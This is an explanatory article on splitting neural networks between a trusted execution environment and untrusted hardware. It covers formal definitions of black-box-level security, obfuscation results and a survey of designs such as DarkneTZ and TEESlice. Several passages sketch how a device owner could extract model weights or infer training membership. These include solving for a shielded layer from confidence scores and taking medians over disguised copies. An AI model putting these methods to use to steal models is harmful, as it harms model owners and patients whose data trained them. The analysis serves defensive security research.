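# Black-box-level security for neural networks split between a trusted execution environment and untrusted hardware

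## Why models are split between trusted and untrusted hardware

TEE-shielded partitioning is meant to prevent a device's owner from copying a neural network that runs on the device. Part of the network runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the hardware that hides its code and data from the owner and the operating system. The rest runs on the untrusted side, where the owner can read all of it. The untrusted side is everything on the device outside the TEE, usually including the graphics processor (GPU). Many designers of these systems claim "black-box-level" security, meaning that the owner learns no more from the exposed part than anyone could learn by sending the model inputs and collecting its answers.

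The problem exists because models now run outside the data centre. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of AI on phones, gives the example of an app that photographs a patch of skin, runs a vision model on the phone and returns a melanoma prediction. The picture never leaves the phone, the answer comes without network delay, and the app works offline. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) adds a legal motive, since rules in health care and finance often limit what a company may send to outside servers.

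When a model runs on a user's device, the user can reverse-engineer the app or dump the device's memory while the model runs. Encrypting the model file does not help much, because the processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study reporting that most mobile apps did not encrypt the file, and that attackers could extract the unencrypted model from memory in the apps that did.

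### Weights, layers and public backbones

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A linear layer multiplies its input *x* by *W*, a matrix of stored numbers called weights, to give *y = xW*. A linear layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs therefore has a million weights and needs a million multiplications. A convolution, the usual layer for images, slides a small grid of weights across the picture and is also linear. Between the linear layers are non-linear ones. The simplest, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and has no weights. Without non-linear layers, a network could compute only linear functions, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one (*xW₁W₂* is *x* times the single matrix *W₁W₂*).

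The linear layers hold nearly all of a network's weights and do nearly all of its computation. For VGG16, a standard image classifier, *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) puts the non-linear share at about 1.5% of the computation on a single processor thread. So the operations that most need a fast processor are also the ones that use the weights the owner wants to keep secret.

Training sets a neural network's weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's answers fit a body of examples. Researchers in this field mostly assume that the owner starts from a public backbone, a model that someone else has already put through expensive pretraining on a large general dataset and published. The owner downloads the backbone and fine-tunes it, which means continuing the training on a smaller private dataset, such as a hospital's labelled skin images. The result is the victim model, the one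 that needs protecting. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this set-up for language models. Because anybody can download the backbone, including the attacker, the owner is in effect trying to hide the difference between the victim model and a public one.

### What the owner stands to lose

Researchers use two baselines as reference points. In the white-box baseline, the attacker can read every weight in the model. In the black-box baseline, the whole model sits inside the TEE, so the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs.

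Answers also vary in how much they contain. A classifier computes a confidence score for every class, but a cautious developer can withhold the scores and release only the predicted class, called label-only output. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, checked whether this is realistic by examining 24 popular Android apps for eight common tasks, and found that all 24 returned only the label.

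Model extraction, one of two attacks that recur throughout the literature, means copying a model's behaviour or weights without permission. Many papers call it model stealing. An attacker with white-box access already has the model file, but one with black-box access has to send inputs, record the labels and train a surrogate model to imitate them. Zhang and colleagues say this usually takes tens of thousands of queries, and the copy is less accurate than the original. The owner loses any lead over competitors that the model provided, along with the money spent on it, which Wang and colleagues say may run to millions of dollars.

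Membership inference means determining whether a given example was in the training data. In the skin-cancer case, a successful attack would reveal that a particular person's picture came from the hospital's files, and therefore that the person was a patient there. The attack works because networks tend to behave differently on examples they were trained on, typically giving more confident predictions. Confidence scores therefore help the attacker, which is one reason to withhold them.

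Research on defences focuses on intellectual property theft more often than research on attacks does. In the 71 papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about a quarter of the attack papers concerned such theft, compared with half of the proposed defences.

### What a TEE isolates, and from whom

Encryption protects data on a disk or travelling over a network, and a TEE protects data while a processor is working on it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested" TEE. An attested TEE provides a digital signature over the code inside it, which a remote party can check with the manufacturer's public key. A model owner can therefore confirm that a stranger's machine is running the expected program before sending it the key that decrypts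 the weights.

A trusted execution environment is meant to protect against the owner of the machine and the operating system the owner controls, whereas ordinary computer security protects the owner against outsiders. Three products come up most often, and they put the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts in different places.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate part of a program, the enclave, whose memory the processor encrypts and authenticates. John Mechalas of Intel claims in the company's *Video Series* on SGX that this protection holds against software attacks even when the application, the operating system and the BIOS are compromised.

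Arm's TrustZone, common on phones, divides a device into two worlds. The normal world runs Android or another full operating system with its apps, and the secure world runs a minimal system with a few trusted programs. A hardware controller can reserve up to eight contiguous memory regions for the secure world and stop the normal world from reading them. Each peripheral also belongs to one world. Phones usually assign the neural processing unit (NPU), the chip that accelerates AI, to the normal world at boot because photo and text-recognition apps need it there.

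A confidential virtual machine, such as one built with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects an entire virtual computer from the host it runs on. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that TDX is considerably easier to use than SGX because existing software runs unchanged. But the user has to trust a full operating system inside the virtual machine, while an SGX enclave needs only a thin software layer.

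None of these is leak-proof. Work on partitioned models usually sets aside attacks on the TEE itself and examines how much the partition would reveal if the hardware worked as intended.

### The cost of shielding everything

The obvious thing to do with a TEE is to put the whole model in it. The usual objection is speed, and the usual number is 50. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that full shielding slows a model by up to 50 times, but the figure is older than that: they cite Tramèr and Boneh's *Slalom*, which dates from 2018. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the gap between TEE and GPU at about 30 times, with the same citation.)

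Tramèr and Boneh compared an SGX enclave, running on one thread of a desktop processor, with an Nvidia TITAN XP, a high-end GPU. On MobileNet, a small image classifier, the enclave processed 16 images a second and the GPU processed 900, or 56 times as many. SGX at the time had only 128 MB of protected memory, while VGG16 takes up around 500 MB, so with large models the enclave spent much of its time moving encrypted pages in and out. MobileNet has just 4.2 million weights and fits easily, so the gap there must come largely from comparing one processor thread with a GPU, and much less from the overhead of isolation. The GPU also drew more power, 85 watts against 30, so its advantage per unit of energy was smaller, about 18 times.

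Newer measurements separate the two overheads and show that the protection itself now usually adds little. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 language models on recent Intel server processors with and without protection. On a single processor, SGX added about 5 to 6% overhead and TDX about 6 to 11%. When a model had to spread over two processors, the overhead rose to 12 to 24% for TDX and up to 230% for SGX, whose drivers handle divided memory badly.

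The remaining problem is the lack of a GPU. In *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025), GPU inference ran about nine times as fast as inference under TDX for small language models. That ratio is rough, because the TDX machine also ran the smallest model more than twice as fast as the unprotected processor in the same test, which isolation can't explain. Even so, the GPU was clearly faster. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) gives the same reason for partitioning, noting that processor-based TEEs lack the matrix throughput of a GPU and add memory and data-movement overhead.

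Phones are the harder case. Wang and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, in TrustZone on a development board with a mobile-class chip. Without the NPU, reading a prompt of 512 tokens (word fragments) took 164 seconds. A cold start added 11.6 seconds, much of it spent clearing a contiguous block of memory and loading and decrypting 8 GB of weights. Keeping the weights permanently in secure memory would avoid most of that delay, but even well-equipped phones have at most 24 GB, so other apps would run short of memory.

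The same team then found a way to let the trusted world use the NPU for the length of a job. With that and a faster loading scheme, the wait for the first token was on average only 5.2 to 28.3% longer than without protection. The case for partitioning is therefore much narrower than it would be if TEEs were always 50 times slower. It holds where the fast processor has to stay outside the trusted area. Many devices still work this way, and Zhou and colleagues analyze only this situation, excluding GPUs with built-in confidential computing.

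### One inference through a partitioned model

Zhang and colleagues illustrate partitioning with a network of four layers, Conv1, ReLU1, Conv2 and ReLU2, two convolutions each followed by a ReLU. Some invented sizes make it concrete. Let the input be a skin picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. Conv1 has 16 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, which makes 432 weights, and Conv2 has two such filters, one for "melanoma" and one for "benign", which makes 288. Suppose the designer shields the last two layers and offloads the first two, one of several possible choices. A single inference then goes like this:

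1. The GPU runs Conv1 on the picture. This takes 442,368 multiplications and produces 16,384 numbers. The attacker, who owns the device, can read the picture, all 432 weights and every one of the results.
2. The GPU runs ReLU1, setting the negative numbers to zero. The attacker can read the outcome of this as well.
3. Those 16,384 numbers cross into the TEE, which runs Conv2 in another 294,912 multiplications. The attacker sees what goes in, but neither the 288 weights nor the results.
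4. The TEE runs ReLU2, adds up the values for each class and releases the name of the class with the higher total. The attacker reads one word. The two totals, which would serve as confidence scores, stay inside.

The GPU has done 60% of the multiplications. It could do all of them if both convolutions ran on the GPU and the TEE kept only the two ReLUs, which together take 18,432 comparisons. But every weight would then leave the TEE, so the designer would have to disguise the weights first. In the designs Zhou and colleagues study, the TEE sends the GPU a scrambled matrix in place of *W*, gets back a scrambled product, and converts it to the correct *xW* with little computation. Data also has to pass between the TEE and the GPU before and after every linear layer, and the attacker can record each transfer.

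With the first cut, the attacker sees the picture and the word, as in the black-box baseline, plus 432 weights and, for each picture, 16,384 intermediate numbers. It isn't obvious how much these would help an attacker. The argument that they are harmless is that the exposed half cannot produce a diagnosis without Conv2, and that the first layers of an image network mostly detect edges and colours that any such network would need. According to Zhang and colleagues, the field's working assumption is that the exposed part reveals little beyond what a black-box interface would.

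They doubt it because the backbone is public. Fine-tuning normally adjusts all the layers, so those 432 weights also carry traces of the hospital's pictures, and the attacker can compare them with the published originals. An attacker who wants a surrogate can also start from the victim's real first layers, take the missing layers from the backbone, and use queries only to correct the layers taken from the backbone. Whether a partition is as safe as a black box therefore depends on how much the offloaded part helps an attacker who already has the answers and the public backbone.

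## What "as secure as a black box" means formally

Designers of partitioned models use "black-box-level" for claims of very different strength. The strongest is that any efficient attacker, whatever their goal, could have produced everything they see on the device by querying a black box. A weaker claim is that seeing the offloaded part makes attackers no more likely to achieve one particular goal, such as copying the model. The weakest is that the attacks tested did about as well against the partitioned model as against a fully shielded one. Zhou and colleagues complain that much of the field doesn't show even this, because designers show that a few obvious attacks fail and then declare the scheme secure.

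### Simulation

The view is everything the attacker observes. For a partitioned model, it contains the offloaded weights, every value that crosses the TEE boundary, and the model's answers. A simulator is an algorithm that tries to fake this view using only the answers to inputs it sends to a black box holding the victim model and a list of facts that the owner admits to revealing. Cryptographers call this list the leakage, and for a partitioned model it would typically contain the architecture, the identity of the public backbone and the running time.

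Write *w* for the victim's weights, *f* for the function from inputs to labels that they compute, and *L(w)* for the leakage. A design meets the simulation definition if for every efficient attacker *A* there is an efficient simulator *S* such that every efficient test *D* satisfies

| Pr[*D*(View of *A*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(output of *S*, given *L(w)* and queries to *f*) = 1] | ≤ ε

*D* is an algorithm that receives either a real view or a fake one and outputs 1 or 0. It may have access to the weights and the training data. ε is tiny, and "efficient" rules out attackers who could break encryption by trying every key.

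The definition implies that any attack on the partitioned model can be turned into a black-box attack. Running the attack on the simulator's fake view requires only the leakage and black-box queries. Suppose the attack succeeds with probability *p* on the real view and *q* on the fake one. The referee could run the attack on whichever view it receives, check whether it succeeded, and answer 1 if it did. That would separate real views from fake ones by |*p* − *q*|, which the definition limits to at most ε. So the black-box attack succeeds with probability at least *p* − ε.

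The same proof covers any attack whose success the referee can check, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For extraction, the referee measures the surrogate's accuracy on held-out examples. For membership inference, it checks whether the example is in the training data.

The value of such a proof depends partly on how many queries the simulator makes. If the attacker runs the model a thousand times and the simulator needs a million queries to fake the result, the matching black-box attack also needs a million queries, and queries are the main resource that black-box extraction uses. A useful definition for models should therefore allow the simulator only as many queries as the attacker makes.

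The definition also depends on the leakage *L(w)*. An owner could "prove" any design secure by putting all the weights into *L(w)*, because the simulator would then know everything. A simulation claim means little until its author lists what *L(w)* contains. The simulator must be able to fake anything the attacker can observe that isn't on that list.

### A two-layer example

A toy classifier receives two positive numbers, *x₁* and *x₂*, and answers "melanoma" or "benign". Its first layer runs on the GPU, where it multiplies *x₁* by a weight *a* and leaves *x₂* unchanged. The rest runs in the TEE, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplies the first number by a weight *b*, and answers "melanoma" if the result is larger than the second number. In the public backbone, *a* and *b* are both 1. To fit the owner's private data, the product *ab* must be 1.2.

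Suppose first that the owner freezes the public layer and trains only the shielded one, so that *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.2. The attacker sees the two inputs, the weight *a*, the GPU's results and the label. A simulator can reproduce this view by looking up *a* in the public backbone, doing the multiplication itself and querying the black box for the label. The simulated view is identical to the real one, so ε is zero.

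Suppose that fine-tuning changes the offloaded layer instead, giving *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1. The model returns the same labels as before, but the attacker can read 1.2 off the GPU, guess that *b* is still close to its public value, and obtain the owner's model without making any queries. A black-box attacker would have to find the factor by fixing *x₁* at 1, varying *x₂* and watching where the label flips. Each query halves the remaining range, so narrowing a range of 0 to 2 down to 0.001 takes 11 queries. The difference in queries is far larger for a real network with millions of weights.

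No simulator can close this gap. The weights *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.8 also multiply to 1.2, so this third model gives the same label as the second on every input. A simulator that receives only labels and the leakage must behave identically with both models, but the exposed weight is 1.2 in the second and 1.5 in the third. For at least one of them, the simulator will output the wrong weight at least half the time, however many queries it makes.

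Public weights are not sufficient, because the values sent to the GPU can also reveal private weights. If the TEE did the private multiplication first and the GPU did the comparison, the GPU would receive 1.2 × *x₁*. An attacker who chose *x₁* could divide by it to recover the private weight, 1.2. A simulator can't compute that number from the label, which is all the black box gives. Zhang and colleagues' attacks led them to the same two requirements. They want offloaded weights that weren't trained on private data, and their design encrypts the values that travel between the TEE and the GPU.

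### Obfuscation, and why it needs hardware

Cryptographers developed this definition for ordinary programs, before it was applied to partitioned models, and called it virtual black-box obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a program as scrambled code that computes the same function. The code is secure in this sense if nobody can efficiently learn anything from it that they couldn't also learn by querying the program as a black box. With such an obfuscator, a model owner could scramble the network and hand it over without needing a TEE.

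Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no software obfuscator can make every program's code reveal only what queries to the program would reveal. Their proof relies on the fact that code, unlike a black box, can be given to another program as input. Suppose program C contains two long random strings, and outputs the second when its input is the first, and zero otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on C's first string, and outputs 1 if the result is C's second string, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who has the code for both, however scrambled, can run D on C and get 1. They would get 0 if C were replaced by a program that always outputs zero. But someone who can only query the two programs would have to guess a long random string to notice the replacement.

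Some simple programs are exempt from this result, but neural networks in general are not, because a network can imitate any logic circuit. Cryptographers have studied a weaker property, indistinguishability obfuscation, which the result does not rule out. It was far too slow for practical use when Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) looked for an alternative in *HOP*. They cite a case where obfuscating a program that outputs zero on all inputs but one took about 3.3 hours, and running the obfuscated program once took about three minutes.

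HOP is a processor with a secret key built in. The sender encrypts a program under that key, and the receiver runs it on inputs of their choice and learns only the outputs. The trick with C and D no longer works because the receiver holds C only as ciphertext, which can't be run outside the processor.

The security proof compares HOP with an imaginary trusted party that stores the program, accepts inputs and returns outputs. Everything else the receiver sees has to be simulatable from those outputs and a few public numbers, such as the running time, the amount of memory and the lengths of the input and output. Nayak and colleagues had to change the hardware in several places to make this true:

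- **Running time.** The sender fixes one running time for all inputs and publishes it. The processor always takes that long, so the time an individual run takes carries no further information.
- **Memory addresses.** Large programs need memory outside the chip, where the receiver can watch which addresses the processor reads. HOP uses Oblivious RAM, a technique that keeps moving data around so that the addresses look the same for any program of that size. It also makes these accesses on a fixed schedule.
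- **Replays.** If the receiver can pause a program, they can restart it from an old saved state and compare the two runs. With ordinary Oblivious RAM, that could reveal whether the program had read the same address twice. HOP's design derives its random choices from the key, the program and the input, so a replay just repeats what the receiver has already seen.

A naive version of the processor ran about 10,000 times slower than an unprotected one. The optimised prototype, which did not yet support pausing, was 8 to 76 times slower. A neural network should be an easier case than an arbitrary program, because when its architecture is public, so is the order in which most layers read their weights. But the definition covers everything the attacker can see, and even HOP excludes power measurements, heat and deliberately induced hardware faults.

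HOP also can't count queries, a limit that matters for models. Its processor keeps only its key between runs, so the receiver can always restore an earlier state. Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, modelled hardware closer to SGX, which lets a program keep secret memory between runs and signs its outputs. They proved that such hardware gives "stateful obfuscation", in which the attacker learns only what they would from a black box that remembers past queries. Their example is a hospital database that answers statistical questions until a privacy budget runs out and then refuses. They also showed that hardware without memory can't provide this, even with a perfect virtual black-box obfuscator.

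Pass and colleagues also found that treating a secure processor as an all-purpose trusted party can fail. An attacker sees the processor's signatures, and a simulator cannot forge them because it has no signing key. In some of their protocols, they had to add a special entry point to the protected program so that the simulator could get a chosen output signed. They do not claim that any existing processor meets their model.

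### MLCapsule

*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) applied this way of thinking to machine learning and claimed the first formal model for the security of locally deployed models. Its system lets a company that sells predictions online move the model to the customer's machine without revealing the weights. Every layer runs inside an SGX enclave, which also decrypts the weights.

Hanzlik and colleagues call their security property "ML model secrecy". It requires that the customer could simulate the local system using only the company's online interface. Any attack on the local copy would therefore also work on the online service. They treat the architecture as public and only the weights as secret, so the definition allows the architecture to leak.

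MLCapsule shields the whole model, so it is a version of the black-box baseline rather than a partition, and simulation is much easier. Apart from answers, the attacker sees mostly encrypted weights, which a simulator can replace with encrypted zeros because nobody can tell them apart without the key. In a partitioned model, the GPU has to compute with the offloaded weights, so they can't be ordinary ciphertext, and proving security requires showing how a simulator would produce them.

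Even when a model is fully shielded, whether it is as secure as an online service depends on the hardware. Hanzlik and colleagues proved their result for an abstract secure processor and tested the system on SGX, but warned that a recent attack had made that generation of SGX unfit for real use. They also wanted to preserve payment per query (Google's image service charged $1.50 per thousand requests at the time). An enclave can count queries, but SGX stores its encrypted state on the untrusted side and cannot detect by itself when that state is out of date. A customer could therefore reset the counter by supplying an old copy. Hanzlik and colleagues suggest hardware counters as one remedy. Without such protection, the local model is a black box with unlimited free queries, which is a worse baseline for the owner than the online service.

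### A game for model extraction

A claim about one kind of attack can do without a simulator. Cryptographers often define security through a game, which states what an attacker receives and what counts as winning. Zhou and colleagues give such a game for model extraction. It applies to designs that offload disguised weights, and the TEE changes the disguise from time to time. The attacker follows the protocol but records everything on the untrusted side. Their view consists of:

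- the public backbone and a description of the disguising method, without its secret keys;
- labelled examples for the task, at most *B* of them;
- up to *T* differently disguised versions of the model and, for every offloaded layer in each version, the input, the disguised weights and their product;
- the answers available through the normal interface.

The attacker may use any efficient method, including choosing later queries in light of earlier answers, and finally outputs a surrogate model. They win if

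Acc(surrogate) ≥ Acc(victim) − δ

where both accuracies come from the same evaluation set and δ is the shortfall that still counts as a successful theft. Limiting *T* matters because several disguised versions of the same weights can reveal more than one.

This definition of a successful theft doesn't refer to the black box. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with ViT-Base, an image classifier, on a task with 100 classes, an attacker with full access to the weights had 90.4% accuracy, and the black-box attack reached 68.4%. If we take 90.4% as the victim's accuracy and set δ at 5 percentage points, an attack that reached 85% would lose the game, even though the offloaded weights had improved it by more than 16 points over the black box. With δ at 25 points, the black-box attack would also win, so we could learn nothing about the partition from a win.

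A black-box claim therefore needs two versions of the game, one with the full view and one in which the attacker gets the same backbone, the same *B* examples and the same answers, but nothing from the offloaded layers. The claim is that for every efficient attacker *A* in the first version, there is an efficient attacker *A′* in the second such that

Pr[*A* wins] − Pr[*A′* wins] ≤ ε

and it should hold for every δ the owner cares about. Zhou and colleagues don't claim this for any scheme, including their own. (They do use a simulator in a theorem about combining disguises, but it starts from the view of a single disguise, not from black-box access.)

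Simulation implies this two-version claim, because the attacker *A′* can run *A* on the simulated view and the referee can check the winning condition by measuring accuracy. The two-version claim doesn't imply simulation. For example, a design could be simulatable except for a random serial number that the owner writes into the exposed file. No simulator could guess the number, so the design fails the simulation definition, but the number doesn't help anyone copy the model. A more harmful example is an offloaded part that reveals who was in the training data but is useless for building a surrogate. The extraction game wouldn't detect this leak, so the owner would need a separate game for membership inference.

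### Parity in experiments

Most of the evidence on partitioned models comes from running attacks and comparing their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues divide an attack's accuracy against a design by its accuracy against the black-box baseline, then average this relative accuracy over models and datasets. A value of 1.00 means the offloaded part gave the attack no measured advantage. Zhou and colleagues use the same ratio for extraction.

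Zhang and colleagues also turn parity into a rule for choosing how much of a model to shield. Let *C* be a configuration, for example "the last three layers in the TEE". They write Security(*C*) for the measured risk and Utility(*C*) for the cost, so lower is better for both, despite the names. The best configuration is the one with the lowest Utility(*C*) among those satisfying

| Security(*C*) − Security(black box) | < Δ

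where the owner picks Δ. The cost is the share of the model's arithmetic that the TEE has to do. For the risk they use seven measures in turn, three for extraction and four for membership inference. Taken literally, the absolute value also rejects a configuration on which attacks do much worse than on the black box, which an owner would hardly mind.

Ratios are hard to compare across attacks because the black-box accuracies differ. For membership inference, the black-box accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests is 50%, the same as guessing, so the ratio cannot exceed 2.00. For extraction on a task with 100 classes, their black-box attack against one model was 10.7% accurate, so the ratio could exceed 9. A ratio of 1.40 would mean 70% accuracy in the membership test and about 15% in the extraction test.

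Averages can also hide wide variation. Zhang and colleagues describe their own design as comparable to black-box protection, with an average of 1.23 for extraction over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Dividing the accuracies in their table gives individual ratios from 0.71 to 2.11. In a further test with varying numbers of queries, they found no statistically significant difference from the black box (*p* = 0.81), but a test can fail to detect a difference that exists. Showing that the difference is smaller than some Δ would take a test designed for that purpose.

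The biggest weakness is that parity depends on which attack the researchers chose. Zhou and colleagues ran two attacks on the same disguised weights. The naive attack, which trained a surrogate directly from the disguised weights, did worse than the black-box attack, with average ratios of about 0.65. The other attack, which first worked out the disguise, reached about 1.45, almost the same as full access to the weights. A designer who had tried only the naive attack could have reported better than black-box security for schemes that reveal nearly everything. Parity against a list of attacks therefore can't establish the game-based claim, which covers every efficient attacker, let alone the simulation-based claim.

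Simulation implies parity if the baseline is strong enough. If a simulator exists, any attack on the partition has a black-box counterpart with almost the same expected accuracy. But researchers divide by the accuracy of the black-box attack they ran, which may not be the best one available, so Zhou and colleagues call their baseline an empirical reference point rather than a formal bound. A perfectly simulatable design could score above 1.00 because the attack on it used a better starting model than the baseline attack did. This may explain part of Zhang and colleagues' score of 1.23, since the surrogates they used against their own design had a different architecture from those in the black-box baseline.

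## What the attacker is assumed to know, see and do

The value of a black-box security claim depends on what its designer assumes an attacker on the device can know, see and do, and these assumptions vary widely from one designer to another.

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) runs a network's last layers in the TEE and leaves the earlier ones unprotected. Its attacker can read everything outside the TEE but only wants to find out who was in the training data. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) keeps the non-linear layers in the TEE and offloads disguised linear ones. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) disguises the whole network, so the TEE handles only the input and the output. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) breaks convolution filters into pieces and mixes in fake ones.

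TEESlice is Zhang and colleagues' own design, which runs small private modules in the TEE alongside a public backbone trained without private data. SOTER shields randomly chosen layers and multiplies the others by secret numbers. ArrowCloak changes the directions of the weight vectors before offloading them. The table follows Zhang and colleagues' description of SOTER's assumptions and Zhou and colleagues' description of ArrowCloak's.

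| Design | What the attacker should not achieve | Known in advance | Queries or data | Output | Position outside the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ (Mo and colleagues) | Membership inference | Not stated | Not stated | Normalised predictions | Full access |
| SOTER | Extraction or membership inference beyond the black box | Not stated | Not stated | Label | Not stated |
| ShadowNet (Sun and colleagues) | Learning more than the query interface reveals | Some architecture, such as the number and type of linear layers | No limit stated | Whatever the interface returns | Controls and observes everything; false GPU results excluded |
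| TEESlice (Zhang and colleagues) | Extraction or membership inference beyond the black box | Public backbone and architecture | Under 1% of the training data | Label | Controls the GPU; the TEE can check its results |
| ArrowCloak | Extraction | Public backbone | Typically under 1% of the training data | Not stated | Sees disguised weights and GPU products |
| Amulet (Mao and colleagues) | Learning more than black-box access reveals | Not stated | Unlimited, with freely chosen inputs | Final answer without scores | Controls everything |
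| MirageNet (Zheng and colleagues) | Extraction beyond the black box | Public backbone, architecture and disguising method | Up to 10% of the training data | Not stated | Observes everything |
| Zhou and colleagues | Extraction | Public backbone and disguising method | Typically under 1% of the training data | Normal interface | Follows the protocol and records everything |

### The backbone and the method

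Mo and colleagues report that shielding the output layer alone reduces membership inference to random guessing. Zhang and colleagues tested the same arrangement against an attacker who takes the missing layer from a public backbone and trains the copy on the victim's labels. This attacker inferred membership correctly about 64% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the black-box attacker. Both attackers started from the public backbone, so the extra 14 points came from the exposed layers. Zhang and colleagues say the earlier tests used a naive attacker, who had no public model to start from.

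The choice of backbone is hard to keep secret because there aren't many popular backbones, and an exposed layer is easy to compare with all of them. Huang and colleagues describe a tool that identified the pretrained models behind Android apps and used them to craft misleading inputs. It succeeded against 38 of 53 apps built on pretrained models. Those apps exposed the whole model, so the attacker had more information than a well-disguised model would reveal. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless assume that the attacker can identify the backbone with standard fingerprinting techniques.

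If the owner trained the model from scratch, there would be no public backbone, so an attacker could not recover disguised weights by comparing them with public ones. This would help less in a design like DarkneTZ, where the attacker can still copy the exposed layers exactly. The owner would also lose the savings that made fine-tuning attractive.

Zheng and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the disguise works and lacks only the secret values, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. This assumption is sensible here because the attacker has the software on their own device and can study it for as long as they like.

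### Labels, scores and generated text

The type of output can matter more for a partitioned model than for a fully shielded one. Suppose the TEE holds only the last linear layer and returns confidence scores. Write *h* for the list of numbers entering that layer, which the attacker can read, and *wᵢ* and *bᵢ* for the weights and the constant belonging to class *i*. The layer computes *zᵢ = h·wᵢ + bᵢ*, and the usual formula, softmax, turns these totals into scores:

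*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

The sum is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker divides one score by another:

log(*pᵢ* / *pₖ*) = *h*·(*wᵢ − wₖ*) + (*bᵢ − bₖ*)

The attacker knows the left side of the equation and *h*, the input to the shielded layer. If *h* contains 512 numbers, 513 sufficiently varied pictures give the attacker enough linear equations to solve for the differences between classes. Those differences determine every prediction, so the attacker has effectively recovered the layer. If the whole model were in the TEE, the scores would be much less useful because *h* would be hidden. If the model outputs only labels, the attacker learns which class had the largest total for each picture, which is weaker information than an equation.

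Zhang and colleagues surveyed 24 real apps to check whether the apps could manage with labels alone, and all 24 did. For each of eight tasks, including text, speech and face recognition, the researchers picked the three most downloaded apps across Google Play and two Chinese app stores and checked the outputs by hand.

The sample has only 20 distinct app names, because three face apps appear under more than one task. Some of the outputs are labels only in a loose sense, since a text scanner returns a string of characters and a hand tracker presumably returns positions. The survey suggests that many apps don't need to display confidence scores. But it doesn't show that these apps hide the scores from someone who can read the phone's memory, which would require a TEE or something similar.

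Generative models fit the assumption badly. A language model picks one token after another from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so a 200-token answer contains 200 labels. An attacker limited to 500 prompts could still collect 100,000 labels. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, the attacker can also estimate the hidden scores by repeating a prompt. After 1,000 repeats, the estimate for a first token with a probability of 30% would typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points. Always choosing the most likely token would prevent this but change how the model writes. Image generators have no obvious equivalent of a label.

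The evidence on language models mostly doesn't address the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice on BART, a language model, using three datasets that only require sorting sentences or sentence pairs into two classes. Huang and colleagues say that research on mobile AI security still concentrates on image classification.

### Values and copies on the untrusted side

Even a perfect disguise of a linear layer fails if the attacker sees the layer's true input *x* and true output *y = xW*. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, the attacker can solve for every weight from 1,000 linearly independent examples, without looking at the disguised matrix. The TEE therefore has to hide at least one of *x* and *y*. Sun and colleagues mask both, except for the model's input and final answer, which the attacker knows anyway. Zhou and colleagues' setting hides only the true output.

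The next layer can undo this protection. Suppose the TEE applies ReLU to the corrected product and sends the result to the GPU unmasked. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so every positive number sent is an entry of *xW* and gives the attacker one more equation for the weights. Limiting queries would hardly help in a convolutional network. In the skin-picture example, each Conv2 filter has 144 weights and slides over 1,024 positions. If half of its outputs were positive and sent unmasked, a single picture would give about 512 equations for 144 unknowns.

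The attacker may also see the same weights in several disguises. Designers commonly change the secret values every few rounds, because a fixed disguise would let the attacker gather more and more observations of it. But each change puts another version of the same weights on the untrusted side. Suppose the TEE adds random numbers to 1% of the weights and picks a new 1% each time. An attacker with one copy doesn't know which weights are wrong. With three copies, they can take the middle of the three values for each weight, which goes wrong only if at least two copies altered that weight. The chance of this is

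3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about three weights in 10,000. Real schemes also reorder and rescale the columns, so the attacker has to line the copies up first, and Zhou and colleagues' attack begins with this step.

Some designers disguise the model only once. In Amulet, the TEE does this after downloading the model, and the untrusted side keeps the result. This limits what one installation exposes, but an attacker might get a second copy with a different disguise by reinstalling the app or buying another phone. The owner could prevent this by using the same disguise for every installation, but then one successful attack would work on all of them.

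### Recording or interfering

Zhou and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious attacker, who follows the protocol but records everything they can see. This is reasonable for a cloud company, which could damage its reputation if customers noticed wrong results. It is harder to defend for someone attacking their own phone, because nobody else would notice if they broke the protocol.

A dishonest owner can interfere with the computation as well as observe it. In DarkneTZ, an ordinary program runs the exposed layers and passes their output to the TEE through shared memory, so the attacker can replace that output with any list of numbers. If the TEE holds only the last linear layer, sending all zeros reveals which class has the largest constant. Sending a large positive number in one position and zeros elsewhere reveals which class has the largest weight there. The attacker can therefore query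 a single linear layer directly, and such a layer is far easier to copy than a deep network. Interference also breaks the simulation argument, because the black box accepts only pictures and the simulator cannot query it with a list of numbers that no picture would produce.

The TEE can catch false results from the GPU without redoing the work. Zhang and colleagues use a test called Freivalds' algorithm. The TEE chooses a secret random column of numbers *s* and computes *Ws* in advance. When the GPU returns *y* as the supposed value of *xW*, the TEE checks whether

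*y·s = x·(Ws)*

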